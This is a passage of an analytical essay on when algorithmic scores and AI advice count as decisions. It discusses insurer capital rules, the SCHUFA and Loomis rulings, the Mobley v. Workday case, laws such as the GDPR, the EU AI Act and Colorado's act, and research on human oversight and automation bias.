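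Insurers' sales near the cut-offs between classes also show whether the model's output was binding in practice. A life insurer's charge jumps from 1.3% to 4.6% when the gap passes 2.95%, although a security with a gap of 3.0% is hardly riskier than one with a gap of 2.9%. Comparing securities on either side of a cut-off is therefore close to an experiment that changes only the class. Becker and colleagues found that life insurers were between 1.2 and 6.3 percentage points more likely to sell a security just above a cut-off than one just below it. Property insurers responded at only one of the five cut-offs.

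### Were the old requirements too high?

NAIC defends the change by pointing out that, without it, charges would have risen sevenfold when insurers were losing money and could hardly raise new equity. Many would have had to sell the same securities at once, lowering prices and causing more losses, much as collateral calls did at AIG. NAIC could not relax the requirement for individual companies, so lowering it for everyone may have been the only way to keep many insurers out of state control.

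The old method also charged the same percentage of a bond's book value no matter how far the insurer had written it down. A CCC rating reflects heavy expected losses, but an insurer that has written the bond down to 50 cents on the dollar has already recorded many of them, so a somewhat lower percentage was sensible. Mortgage securities later recovered strongly, though that may have been as much luck as good judgment by the regulators.

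This defence justifies emergency relief for securities insurers already held, but not making the relief permanent or extending it to new purchases. An insurer that bought a risky bond in 2012 did not need relief to avoid a forced sale. Becker and Opp make this objection in both studies, and it is the most convincing part of their case against the reform.

They also consider whether the industry influenced the rules. Large life insurers gained most, and two of them, MetLife and the Teachers Insurance and Annuity Association, together saved $3 billion in required capital. But life insurers also held more mortgage securities, so capital relief would have favoured them even without lobbying.

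### Finer classes and private ratings

Ratings still determined the class of every other kind of rated bond. An A− bond pays more interest than an AAA bond, but both were in class 1 and had the same charge, so insurers tended to buy the weaker bonds within each class. In 2021 NAIC replaced the six classes with twenty, roughly one for each notch on the agencies' scales. The charge for an AAA bond fell from 0.39% to 0.16%, and the charge for an A− bond rose from 0.39% to 1.02%. NAIC and the life insurers' trade association had commissioned recommendations for the new charges from Moody's Analytics, a sister company of the Moody's rating agency.

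The reform treated public and private ratings alike, although outsiders can't see a private rating and so can't compare it with other agencies' opinions or with how the bond later performs. *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that privately rated bonds grew from about 5% of life insurers' bonds at the end of 2020 to 10.4% at the end of 2024.

To find out how much the reform contributed, the researchers calculated the average charge on each insurer's 2020 bonds under the old and new schedules. An insurer with only AAA bonds would have gained 0.23 percentage points from the change, and one with only A− bonds would have lost 0.63. The researchers then checked whether the insurers that lost more also bought more privately rated bonds.

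The privately rated share of an insurer's bonds rose by 0.77 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure to the reform (0.16 percentage points). That increase is about half of the average share before the reform. Insurers with little spare capital responded most. The shares of more and less exposed insurers had moved in parallel before the reform, although the data include only four quarters from that period. The reform created an estimated $33.3 billion of extra demand for privately placed bonds with private ratings by the end of 2024.

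The researchers also tested whether private ratings are inflated, by comparing the charges that public and private ratings produce:

| Comparison | Charge with a private rating, relative to a public one |
|---|---|
| All bonds in the same year | 0.85 percentage points higher |
| Bonds of the same issuer in the same year, with similar terms | 1.94 points lower |
| The same bond before and after its type of rating changed | 1.76 points lower |

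The result of the first comparison is mainly due to riskier borrowers using private ratings. Comparing bonds from the same issuer removes that difference between borrowers, and the private ratings then look generous. A company's privately rated bonds could still be safer than its other bonds, for example because they have better collateral, and the researchers could control for only some of these differences.

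Privately rated bonds paid 0.95 percentage points more than publicly rated bonds with the same rating, which suggests that investors saw more risk than the rating implied. Comparing bonds from the same issuer gives an estimate too imprecise to confirm this. It is consistent with privately rated bonds paying anywhere from nearly a full percentage point less to slightly more than the issuer's other bonds. The bonds that switched between private and public ratings are better evidence, because their terms stayed the same.

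Gschossmann and colleagues found that about half of the apparent fall in the riskiness of exposed insurers' bonds disappeared once they corrected for this inflation. The theory of rating inflation predicts something like this, because the new schedule rewarded a higher rating at almost every notch.

Smaller agencies such as KBRA, DBRS and Egan-Jones issue most private ratings. In June 2024 NAIC published a report that warned of possible inflation in these ratings, but withdrew it in May 2025 amid disagreement among the agencies. KBRA's *Private Credit* (2026) dismisses a Columbia Business School paper about private ratings as "much ado about nothing", though KBRA has a commercial interest in the matter. The amounts are limited so far. *Private Credit and Life-Insurer Solvency*, from the think tank ICLE, puts private credit at roughly 6% of life insurers' general-account assets in 2025, though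 its definition includes only some privately rated bonds.

### The power to challenge a rating

In August 2024 an NAIC committee voted to let the association's analysts challenge ratings they consider too optimistic, according to the law firm Kramer Levin. NAIC adopted the change that November. *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026) describes it as part of a move from "blind reliance" on ratings to "informed reliance".

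Only a state regulator or a member of NAIC's Securities Valuation Office can start a challenge to a bond's rating. If a committee of the office's analysts agrees that the rating looks unreasonable, it puts the bond under review and asks every insurer that owns it for information. The insurers have 45 days to reply and can get another 45. The office then analyses the bond, discusses its findings with the insurers and decides which class it would give the bond. It can ask for the rating's removal only if that class differs from the one implied by the rating by at least three notches.

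The analysts can't remove the rating themselves. A panel of state regulators hears from the office and the insurer, then votes in private. The insurer can bring the rating agency to the hearing. If the panel rejects the rating, the insurer may use one from another accepted agency. If the bond has no such rating, the office's own class applies. In a later year, the insurer can ask the office to reconsider and reinstate the rating. The office has to publish an anonymous summary of each removal within 45 days and report on all removals every spring.

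Three notches is a high threshold for a challenge. Gschossmann and colleagues compare the rating inflation they found, about 1.9 percentage points of capital, to the difference between a BBB or BBB+ bond and a BB+ bond, which is two or three notches. Many inflated ratings around the edge of investment grade would therefore go unchallenged even if the office assessed every bond correctly. An insurer whose bond has two ratings can also use the other if one is challenged, which gives issuers a reason to buy a second rating.

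NAIC had planned to start using the power in January 2026, but its software wasn't ready. The basic functions were working by August, according to NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force August 13, 2026, Minutes* (2026), which mention no challenge to any rating. In September NAIC nevertheless cited the power when it defended state supervision to Senator Elizabeth Warren, as Claims Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026) reports. The threat of a challenge may already discourage the most generous ratings, but there is no record yet to test that.

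The NAIC still depends heavily on the agencies. After hackers got into part of its systems in June 2026, some agencies stopped sending it their ratings. The NAIC then suspended all new classes based on ratings, and the data feeds resumed only in August.

### Who sets the assumptions, and who can object

In 2009 regulators changed both the source of the risk estimate and the formula that turned it into a capital requirement. The commissioned model predicted defaults about as well as ratings did, so most of the reduction in capital requirements probably came from the new formula. Regulators could have kept using the rating agencies and lowered requirements almost as much by subtracting past write-downs.

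Regulators can also change the result by changing the probabilities they assign to the scenarios. Suppose a security would lose 20% of its principal in a bad scenario, 60% in a severe one and nothing otherwise. If regulators give the bad scenario a probability of 22.5% and the severe one 2.5%, the expected loss is 6%, ignoring discounting. A life insurer that records $100 million of the security at $95 million then needs $1.2 million of capital. If regulators raise the probability of the severe scenario to 7.5%, the expected loss becomes 9% and the capital requirement rises to $4.4 million, although neither the security nor BlackRock's model has changed.

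Public offices that buy AI tools make similar choices. Poland's labour ministry paid for its profiling software and could set the points for each answer and the cut-offs between profiles. A more accurate tool would not have helped someone with 60 points if the ministry had kept the same cut-off and the same rule about who could get training. When the buyer pays the supplier, as NAIC does, the borrower loses its influence over the result, but the buyer can still choose assumptions that suit itself. Becker and Opp found no sign that Pimco or BlackRock favoured securities they owned, so in this case the buyer's choices mattered more than the suppliers' conflicts of interest.

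Insurers can do far more about an unwelcome result than an unemployed person in Poland could. They know their bonds' classes, their trade associations comment on draft rules, and they can bring their own analysis to a hearing. In 2023 the NAIC decided to use its own model for collateralised loan obligations (securities backed by pools of company loans), but it postponed the start several times. In the summer of 2026, after a study by the American Academy of Actuaries, NAIC committees backed a return to agency ratings with new capital charges. By October life insurers were opposing another proposed change, to the charges for asset-backed securities, according to *NAIC proposal hints at wider scrutiny of insurer investments* (St. Clair, 2026).

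This kind of scrutiny mostly corrects mistakes that cost insurers money, because insurers have no reason to report an assumption that saves them money. Policyholders would bear part of the loss if a lenient class let their insurer run short of capital, but they can't start a challenge and rarely know which bonds their insurer owns. In a welfare office, the person scored usually lacks the information to object, so mistakes that deny people help are more likely to go uncorrected.

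## Legal tests that treat advice as a decision

An insurer can argue its case before a panel when regulators challenge a bond's rating, but a person refused a bank loan because of a low score may have no right to an explanation from anyone. Many laws place duties such as giving reasons or hearing objections on whoever makes a decision. The company that calculated the score can say it only advised, and the bank can say one of its employees decided. If a court accepts both arguments, a law against purely automated decisions does not protect the applicant, even if the bank rejects everyone with a low score.

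Courts and legislators have responded by treating some advice as a decision in its own right. They then have to settle how much influence advice must have to count as a decision, and who has to prove that influence.

### SCHUFA and the bank

SCHUFA, a private German company, sells lenders a score for how likely a consumer is to repay. It groups the person with others who have similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as the others did. After SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about a woman known in the case as OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only informed its customers, who made the actual decisions. Rating agencies have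 similarly defended their grades in court as opinions.

The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to read Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them as seriously. Such a decision is lawful only if a contract with the person requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

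In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU split Article 22 of the GDPR into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must significantly affect the person. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the CJEU thought the word broad enough to include a calculated probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. On the third condition, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses a loan "in almost all cases" when an applicant's score is too low. Because the bank "draws strongly" on the score, and the score plays "a determining role" in granting credit, the CJEU held that calculating it was itself a decision under Article 22.

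The ruling works because the judges looked for automation at SCHUFA, where software did the calculation, and for effects at the bank, where an employee may well have signed the refusal. On this reading, a decision had already been made before the file reached the bank, so the employee's signature could no longer make it a human one.

The court treated SCHUFA's credit score as a decision mainly to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score. The bank might have to explain the score but generally couldn't, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. By splitting the work, the two companies could both escape a duty that a bank with its own scoring software would clearly have.

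Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply with Article 22 therefore falls on the credit agency as well as the lender. The judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains. SCHUFA's scoring would be lawful only if one of the three exceptions applied. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant statute regulated the use of scores, not their calculation.

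### A status that depends on the customers

Critics, including Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, observed that SCHUFA's score became a decision because of that one finding about how banks acted.

An agency might sell the same score to a bank and to a landlord. The bank refuses every applicant below 60. The landlord meets the applicants first and uses the score only to choose between two she likes equally. The agency's calculation is a decision in the bank's case but perhaps not in the landlord's, although the software did the same thing in both. The agency may not know how either customer uses the score, so if the landlord became too busy to meet applicants and relied on the score instead, the agency's legal position could change without its knowledge.

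The complaint about predictability is fair, but I don't see how a test of influence could avoid it. An output is binding in practice because of how people use it, so any test that leaves out that use will exclude some binding scores or include some harmless ones. The agency can also learn how its customers use the score more easily than the applicant can, since it can question them or limit their use by contract.

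A second weakness of the finding is that "almost all" describes only how often the bank agreed with a low score. That can't show whether the score drove the refusals, as with the two invented benefits offices, since a careful loan officer might have turned down the same people anyway. It also doesn't show how often a good score led to a loan. The CJEU had to take the facts as the Wiesbaden court gave them, because its job in such cases is to interpret EU law. National courts will have to work out what "draws strongly" means for customers that follow scores less consistently than these banks.

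Austria's Supreme Administrative Court did so two weeks later, in a case about software the public employment service wanted to use to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. The service argued that its counsellors would make the final decision. The court held that this alone did not take the software outside Article 22, and it sent the case back for findings on how far the estimate would determine what counsellors did. Poland's profiling tool would probably have failed such an inquiry, because counsellors there left more than 99% of profiles unchanged.

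### What the applicant can find out

OQ also wanted to know how SCHUFA arrived at her score. A later Austrian case about a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month dealt with that question. The phone company turned a customer away because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment firm, had automatically rated her credit standing as insufficient. An Austrian court found that the firm had not given her "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the GDPR requires, and another court then asked the CJEU what the firm had to tell her.

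According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because few people could understand it. The judges suggested telling the customer how far changes in her data would have altered the result. For example, the firm might write that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of eight months. She could then check whether the eight-month figure was correct.

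A firm that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the firm's interest against the customer's. A country may not make a general rule that excludes trade secrets from the right of access. SCHUFA could therefore no longer refuse disclosure simply by calling its weights secret, though a court might still decide that OQ could not see all of them.

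This kind of explanation covers the score but may leave out the customer's cut-off. If the phone company had raised its minimum score the week before, the applicant could understand her whole assessment and still not know why she had been refused.

### A warning for the judge

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, so people who object to a score must rely on other laws. Eric Loomis relied on his constitutional right to due process. A Wisconsin judge sentenced him to six years in prison after he pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned a report from a commercial tool called COMPAS that rated him a high risk for reoffending. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the company kept its method secret, and that the score described people like him rather than him as an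 individual.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. Judges may consider a risk score but may not let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report containing the score must also carry written warnings for the judge, including that the method is a trade secret, that the scores rest on group data, and that some studies have raised questions about how the tool classifies minority defendants.

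In both cases, the method behind the score was secret and a human formally made the decision. The CJEU put duties on the company that produced the score, while the Wisconsin court put them on the judge and whoever prepared the report. In Europe, information that a company claims is secret goes to a court for assessment, whereas the Wisconsin court included the secrecy in its list of warnings.

The Wisconsin rule depends on judges knowing what influenced them. The sentencing judge said the sentence would have been the same without the score, and the Supreme Court accepted this. It may have been true, since the judge had other reasons, but a judge who didn't notice the score's influence would say the same thing. The warnings don't help much either, because a judge who reads that a score may be unreliable still has to decide how far to discount it, and the warnings don't provide a better estimate.

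### Did Workday take part?

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether the maker of a hiring tool shares responsibility for rejections its customers send. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was rejected each time, sometimes within hours, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). He sued in February 2023. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday had meant to discriminate, and the case now rests on disparate impact, the theory that an apparently neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group.

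American employment discrimination law mainly binds employers, and Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs. But in July 2024 Lin allowed Mobley to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because he had plausibly alleged that the employers delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to interview. Workday said it merely supplied a tool for applying the employers' own criteria. Lin replied that, on Mobley's account, the software was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others (quoted by the law firm Seyfarth).

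That ruling came before anyone had produced evidence, when a judge has to assume the plaintiff's allegations are true. It settled that a supplier can be liable if its software takes part in this way. The parties still dispute whether Workday's software did.

Lin has since let most of the case continue. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, describes her June 2026 ruling that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly acted from its Californian headquarters. She also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment. In July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age claims, according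 to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

The federal government has moved away from disparate impact, the theory behind the case. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces workplace discrimination law, had supported Mobley early on. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that guidance on AI in hiring that the commission had cited later disappeared, and that in April 2025 President Trump directed the commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce the law. Private plaintiffs can still rely on that theory.

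In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the two filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says customers choose whether to switch on the disputed features, which compare résumés with job postings or point recruiters to past applicants. It also says there is no evidence that the features scored most of the people who joined. Workday argues that a court could only judge its role job by job, because each employer's recruiters decide whom to reject.

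This last argument resembles the criticism of the SCHUFA judgment. If a supplier's responsibility depends on how customers use its output, the answer could differ for each of the 11,500 customers. That would make a class action difficult, even if the software influenced recruiters at many of the companies. Few rejected applicants could afford to bring the case alone.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence, because most applicants would be rejected or hear nothing whether or not the feature mattered. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that its recruiting software handled more than 356 million applications in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every thirteen applications. It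 would be better to compare how often recruiters advanced similar applicants with high and low scores, before and after an employer switched the feature on.

Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### Seven ways to draw the line

Legislators can write the test into law so that each court doesn't have to invent one. Colorado did this in 2024 with a broad law on high-risk AI, which it replaced in May 2026. The new act, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers technology whose output will "materially influence" an important decision about a person. The table lists this test and six others, with the year of each.

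| Rule | What it covers | What a human reviewer changes |
|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 (2016) | A significant decision "based solely on automated processing", including a score on which the user "draws strongly" | A genuine human decision falls outside, unless the score already played the determining role |
| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act (2025) | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Meaningful involvement takes the decision outside the rule |
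| EU, AI Act (2024) | Tools for listed uses such as public benefits, unless they don't materially influence the decision, for example because they only prepare for it | Nothing automatically, and tools that profile people can't use the exemption |
| California, privacy agency's rules (2025) | Technology that a business uses to replace or substantially replace human decisions | The tool falls outside if the reviewer understands the output, weighs other information and can change the result |
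| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 (2026) | An output that is "a non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) and affects the outcome | The tool stays covered, and a person with a bad outcome can ask for a review |
| US, White House budget office memo to federal agencies (2025) | AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety | Little, unless the output stops being a principal basis |
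| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making (2019) | Systems that assist or replace a federal official's judgment | The system stays covered |

Some of these duties have not started yet. Colorado's act applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). California businesses have until that date to comply with the privacy agency's rules on automated decisions. EU bodies agreed in May 2026 to delay the AI Act.

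These laws differ more in the role they give the human than in their wording. The UK's law and California's privacy rules don't cover a decision if a human is sufficiently involved in it. In Colorado, a person can request human review after a bad outcome, but the law covers the tool throughout. Adding a competent reviewer therefore reduces an employer's duties in the UK and California, while in Colorado it meets only some of them.

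### An officer who accepts 97%

In an invented example, two benefits officers, Reed and Marsh, each decide 1,000 claims with a tool that recommends refusing 200 and granting 800. Each accepts 97% of the recommendations, but they reject different ones.

| | Reed | Marsh |
|---|---|---|
| Grants a claim the tool would refuse | 28 | 0 |
| Refuses a claim the tool would grant | 2 | 30 |
| Accepts the recommendation overall | 97% | 97% |
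| Refuses when the tool recommends refusal | 86% | 100% |

A court applying the SCHUFA judgment would probably look at the last row, because the CJEU relied on how often a low score led to a refusal. Marsh refuses everyone the tool would refuse, so in Marsh's cases the tool's recommendation looks like a decision in itself. Reed lets 28 of the 200 through, and it is doubtful whether refusing the other 86% counts as refusing in "almost all cases". The overall figure doesn't show this difference. For the reason given earlier, even the last row doesn't prove that the tool caused the refusals.

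The UK test depends on how each officer works. Reed's involvement is probably meaningful, even at 97%, if she reads the file and can depart from the recommendation without trouble, but probably not if she spends fifteen seconds looking for obvious errors. California's privacy rules would lead to a similar inquiry, and they state more clearly what the reviewer has to do. They apply to businesses, not benefits offices, so the officer would have to work for, say, a private lender.

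The AI Act's exemption would not help either office. Assessing eligibility for public benefits is one of the listed uses, and a tool that recommends refusing a particular claimant does more than prepare the file. It also almost certainly profiles the claimant. Canada's test is even easier to apply, because a tool that recommends an outcome clearly assists the official's judgment. The White House memo's test is harder to apply. Marsh always follows a negative recommendation, so the recommendation looks like a principal basis for the refusal, but Reed could argue that the principal basis for her refusals is the file.

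Colorado's act would probably cover the tool in both cases, because it lists recommending as one of the ways an output can affect a decision. The acceptance rate matters if a refused claimant asks for "meaningful human review", because the reviewer must consider the underlying evidence and "not default to the system output". A record like Marsh's would make it harder for an office to justify using her as the reviewer.

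The act requires the office to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and it requires corrections to inaccurate facts but not to "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". A claimant could get a wrong date of birth changed and still have no right to a corrected score. It is also unclear whether the act covers public offices, because it lists public benefits among the decisions it protects but imposes its duties on a "person doing business in Colorado".

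### What a narrow test rewards

If a law covers only decisions made without a human, an organization can avoid it by having an employee approve each recommendation. At fifteen seconds a file, one employee can click through 1,000 recommendations in a little over four hours, which may be much cheaper than explaining each decision and handling appeals. The supplier has a similar reason to describe its product as "decision support" and to write in the contract that the customer always decides. Whether that description is accurate could vary from customer to customer.

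Requiring meaningful involvement makes this harder, but someone then has to check what happened in those fifteen seconds. The claimant can't, and an office has little reason to investigate itself. If it gave its staff old cases with the recommendations reversed and found that they followed the tool anyway, it would have produced the evidence that brings it under the law. An office that never runs the test can honestly say it believes its officers decide. A credit agency in SCHUFA's position has the same reason not to ask how its customers use the scores.

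Under Colorado's liability rules, courts in a discrimination case must divide fault between an AI tool's developer and the organisation that used it, and neither can agree by contract to cover the other's share. The developer is liable only if the customer used the tool as intended and its output materially influenced the decision. Calling a tool advisory does little to protect a developer that has marketed it for ranking applicants, because ranking already counts as influence.

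A wide test also causes problems. Colorado's definition of the technology starts with anything whose output helps to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person. Read literally, this includes calculators, so legislators excluded them by name, along with spell-checkers, databases and some spreadsheets. If every aid needed a notice, people would receive so many that they would stop reading them. A small office might give up software that reminds staff when a claim is missing a document, even though it mostly helps claimants.

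Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the new act to mounting concern about overregulation and notes that it dropped many of the old procedural duties, including impact assessments. Opponents of the earlier law had a reasonable objection to the paperwork, but an impact assessment is also one of the few times an office might learn how its staff treat a score.

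Suppliers can exploit exemptions for harmless aids. Colorado's act exempts tools that only do clerical work for a human reviewer, such as summarising a file, translating it or drafting a document. Most summaries deserve the exemption, but one that opens with "missed three appointments" and leaves the hospital letter explaining them until page four may influence a tired officer as much as a score would. A supplier might also argue that the exemption covers software that drafts refusal letters for an officer to sign. The attorney general can issue rules on what counts as material influence, and may have to address both cases.

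Canada keeps its definition broad and varies the duties instead. A federal department fills in a questionnaire about each system, and the answers place it on one of four impact levels, with heavier requirements at higher levels. A system that only sends reminders about missing documents therefore faces few requirements, and nobody has to pretend that it has no influence. However, disputes then shift to how the questionnaire should be answered, and the department answering it must do the extra work if the level is high.

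## Ways to keep AI advice open to refusal

A law that covers AI advice as well as AI decisions doesn't by itself make the advice easier to refuse. What would help depends on why people follow the advice. An official who has four minutes for each case needs a different remedy from one who has to apply a rule with a fixed cut-off.

### A required human reviewer

The most common remedy is to put a person between the tool and the outcome to catch the tool's mistakes. The EU's AI Act does this for high-risk systems. *Article 14* requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Suppliers must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

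The duty was due to start in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as deciding on public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers delayed the duty partly because standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that suppliers were supposed to follow. By October 2026 those bodies had published only one, on quality management.

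It is still unclear what overseeing an AI system "effectively" will require. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts the oversight duty with Article 22 of the GDPR, whose wording seems to call for a human in every decision. Someone who monitors the whole system and can step in may protect people better than someone who approves each case without looking. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) warns that auditors may turn the duty into a checklist. An office could pass because its staff had attended a course and the screen had an override button, even if staff spent only fifteen seconds on each file.

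*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes a more demanding test, in which overseers need the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, control over their own conduct and suitable intentions. Poland's counsellors had the power to change a profile but little time to learn the facts.

### Green's objection, and some replies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies, including laws, proposals and official guides, and concludes that most evidence is against them. People tend to reject good recommendations and accept bad ones. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct about three times as often as they were. Explaining a recommendation can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without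 removing it. Green also points out that judging someone else's prediction can be harder than making one. Governments ask staff to find mistakes in tools they bought because the tools predict better than the staff do.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and a real product might be wrong less often, but the results show that wrong advice can strongly sway even trained people doing their own job.

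Green also objects that requiring a reviewer makes a bad tool look acceptable and shifts blame to the reviewer. After Detroit police arrested a man because of an obviously wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the *Loomis* judgment has a similar flaw. The court allowed the risk score on condition that it didn't determine the sentence, but the score can't improve sentencing if it never changes a sentence.

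The evidence on reviewers is more mixed than Green suggests. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) share his doubts in *Humanwashing*, but they cite a review of more than a hundred studies that shows when reviewers help. In that review, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance where the AI was better than the people, but improved it where the AI was not. The studies predate today's models, so the AI is probably better than the people more often now. A reviewer may therefore add least where the tool is best, at least if accuracy is all that matters.

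The best evidence against Green comes from a child protection trial. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly gave teams of social workers access to a risk score for some reported families but not others, in a sample of 4,681. The teams had to decide within minutes which families to investigate. The score ran from 1 to 20 and came without a recommendation, and workers could ignore it. Children in the group with the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families in both groups.

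The teams did not simply send investigators to the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that with the score, they spent less time searching old records and more time discussing what had changed in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than the score would have done alone, but they could not test this directly because letting the score decide was neither legal nor practical. The teams also had advantages that many reviewers lack. About five people discussed each case, and they had the caller's new report, which was not available to the tool.

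Green might not object to this tool. He proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that people decide better with it. The public would then review the evidence and could refuse approval. The child protection trial is the kind of evidence he wants. His claim that reviewers legitimise bad tools is harder to assess, because he supports it with examples rather than a comparison of what agencies buy with and without such rules. But the examples are enough to show that an agency shouldn't count a reviewer as a safeguard until it has checked what the reviewer does.

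### Deciding before the advice appears

An office can ask officials to record their own decision before they see the tool's, so that they have something to compare the advice with. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this and similar ways of making people think first, and found that they reduced over-reliance on AI more than explanations did. However, people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most, and *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) notes that users gave the most effective versions the lowest ratings. Staff who are allowed to choose the screen design may therefore pick a less effective one.

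People still move towards the advice after they have committed themselves. Researchers measure this as the weight of advice:

Weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.51, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. For example, a pathologist who first estimates 30%, sees an AI estimate of 50% and settles on 40% gives the advice a weight of 0.5. The advice influenced them more under time pressure, so this remedy probably works least well in the busiest offices.

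Recording the first decision also lets an office see how often advice changes minds, without giving anyone bad advice as an experiment. In this invented example, two offices have the same override rate of 3%:

| Invented figures, 1,000 cases | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| First decision differs from the advice | 30 | 150 |
| Official then switches to the advice | 0 | 120 |
| Final decision differs from the advice | 30 | 30 |

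Officials in East never defer to the tool when they disagree with it, while officials in West defer in 80% of disagreements, or 120 cases. West's deference isn't necessarily bad, since the tool may have been right in most of those cases, but West now knows which files to reread.

The first decision also has to stay hidden from the tool. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial in which some clinicians consulted an AI system before making their own diagnosis and others afterwards. Researchers checked 58 cases for overlap. The AI's output contained all three of the clinician's first diagnoses in 3% of cases when it worked independently, and in 48% when it gave a second opinion on the clinician's work. Nearly all the clinicians said the AI's recommendations made them more confident, but the AI may sometimes have been repeating the opinions of those who had gone first.

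Requiring officials to record their own decision before they see the AI's advice fails if they know the advice is coming and type in anything to get to it. Asking for a first decision in one file out of ten, chosen at random, would take less time and still show how much the tool influences people. An office can do this because it controls when its staff see a score. Investors could hardly do the same, because an analyst usually knows a bond's public rating before starting work.

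### A range instead of one figure

A single score can look more certain than it is. The two admissions models disagreed about most applicants, so an officer might learn more from "between 5 and 8" than from "7". A range should also make it easier for the officer to justify a different decision, because part of their disagreement with the tool falls within that range.

That is an inference from indirect evidence. On average, even a single figure did not sway officers in the admissions experiment. Green lists a related idea, giving people supporting information instead of a recommendation, as promising but in need of testing. The child protection score did well without a recommendation attached, but the trial didn't compare it with a version that had one.

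Giving a range instead of a single score doesn't keep advice open to refusal if a rule turns the range back into one number. If a benefits office refuses everyone whose range starts below 60, the lower end becomes the score. Something similar happened with credit ratings when the Basel table turned approximate grades into exact risk weights.

### Reasons for agreeing

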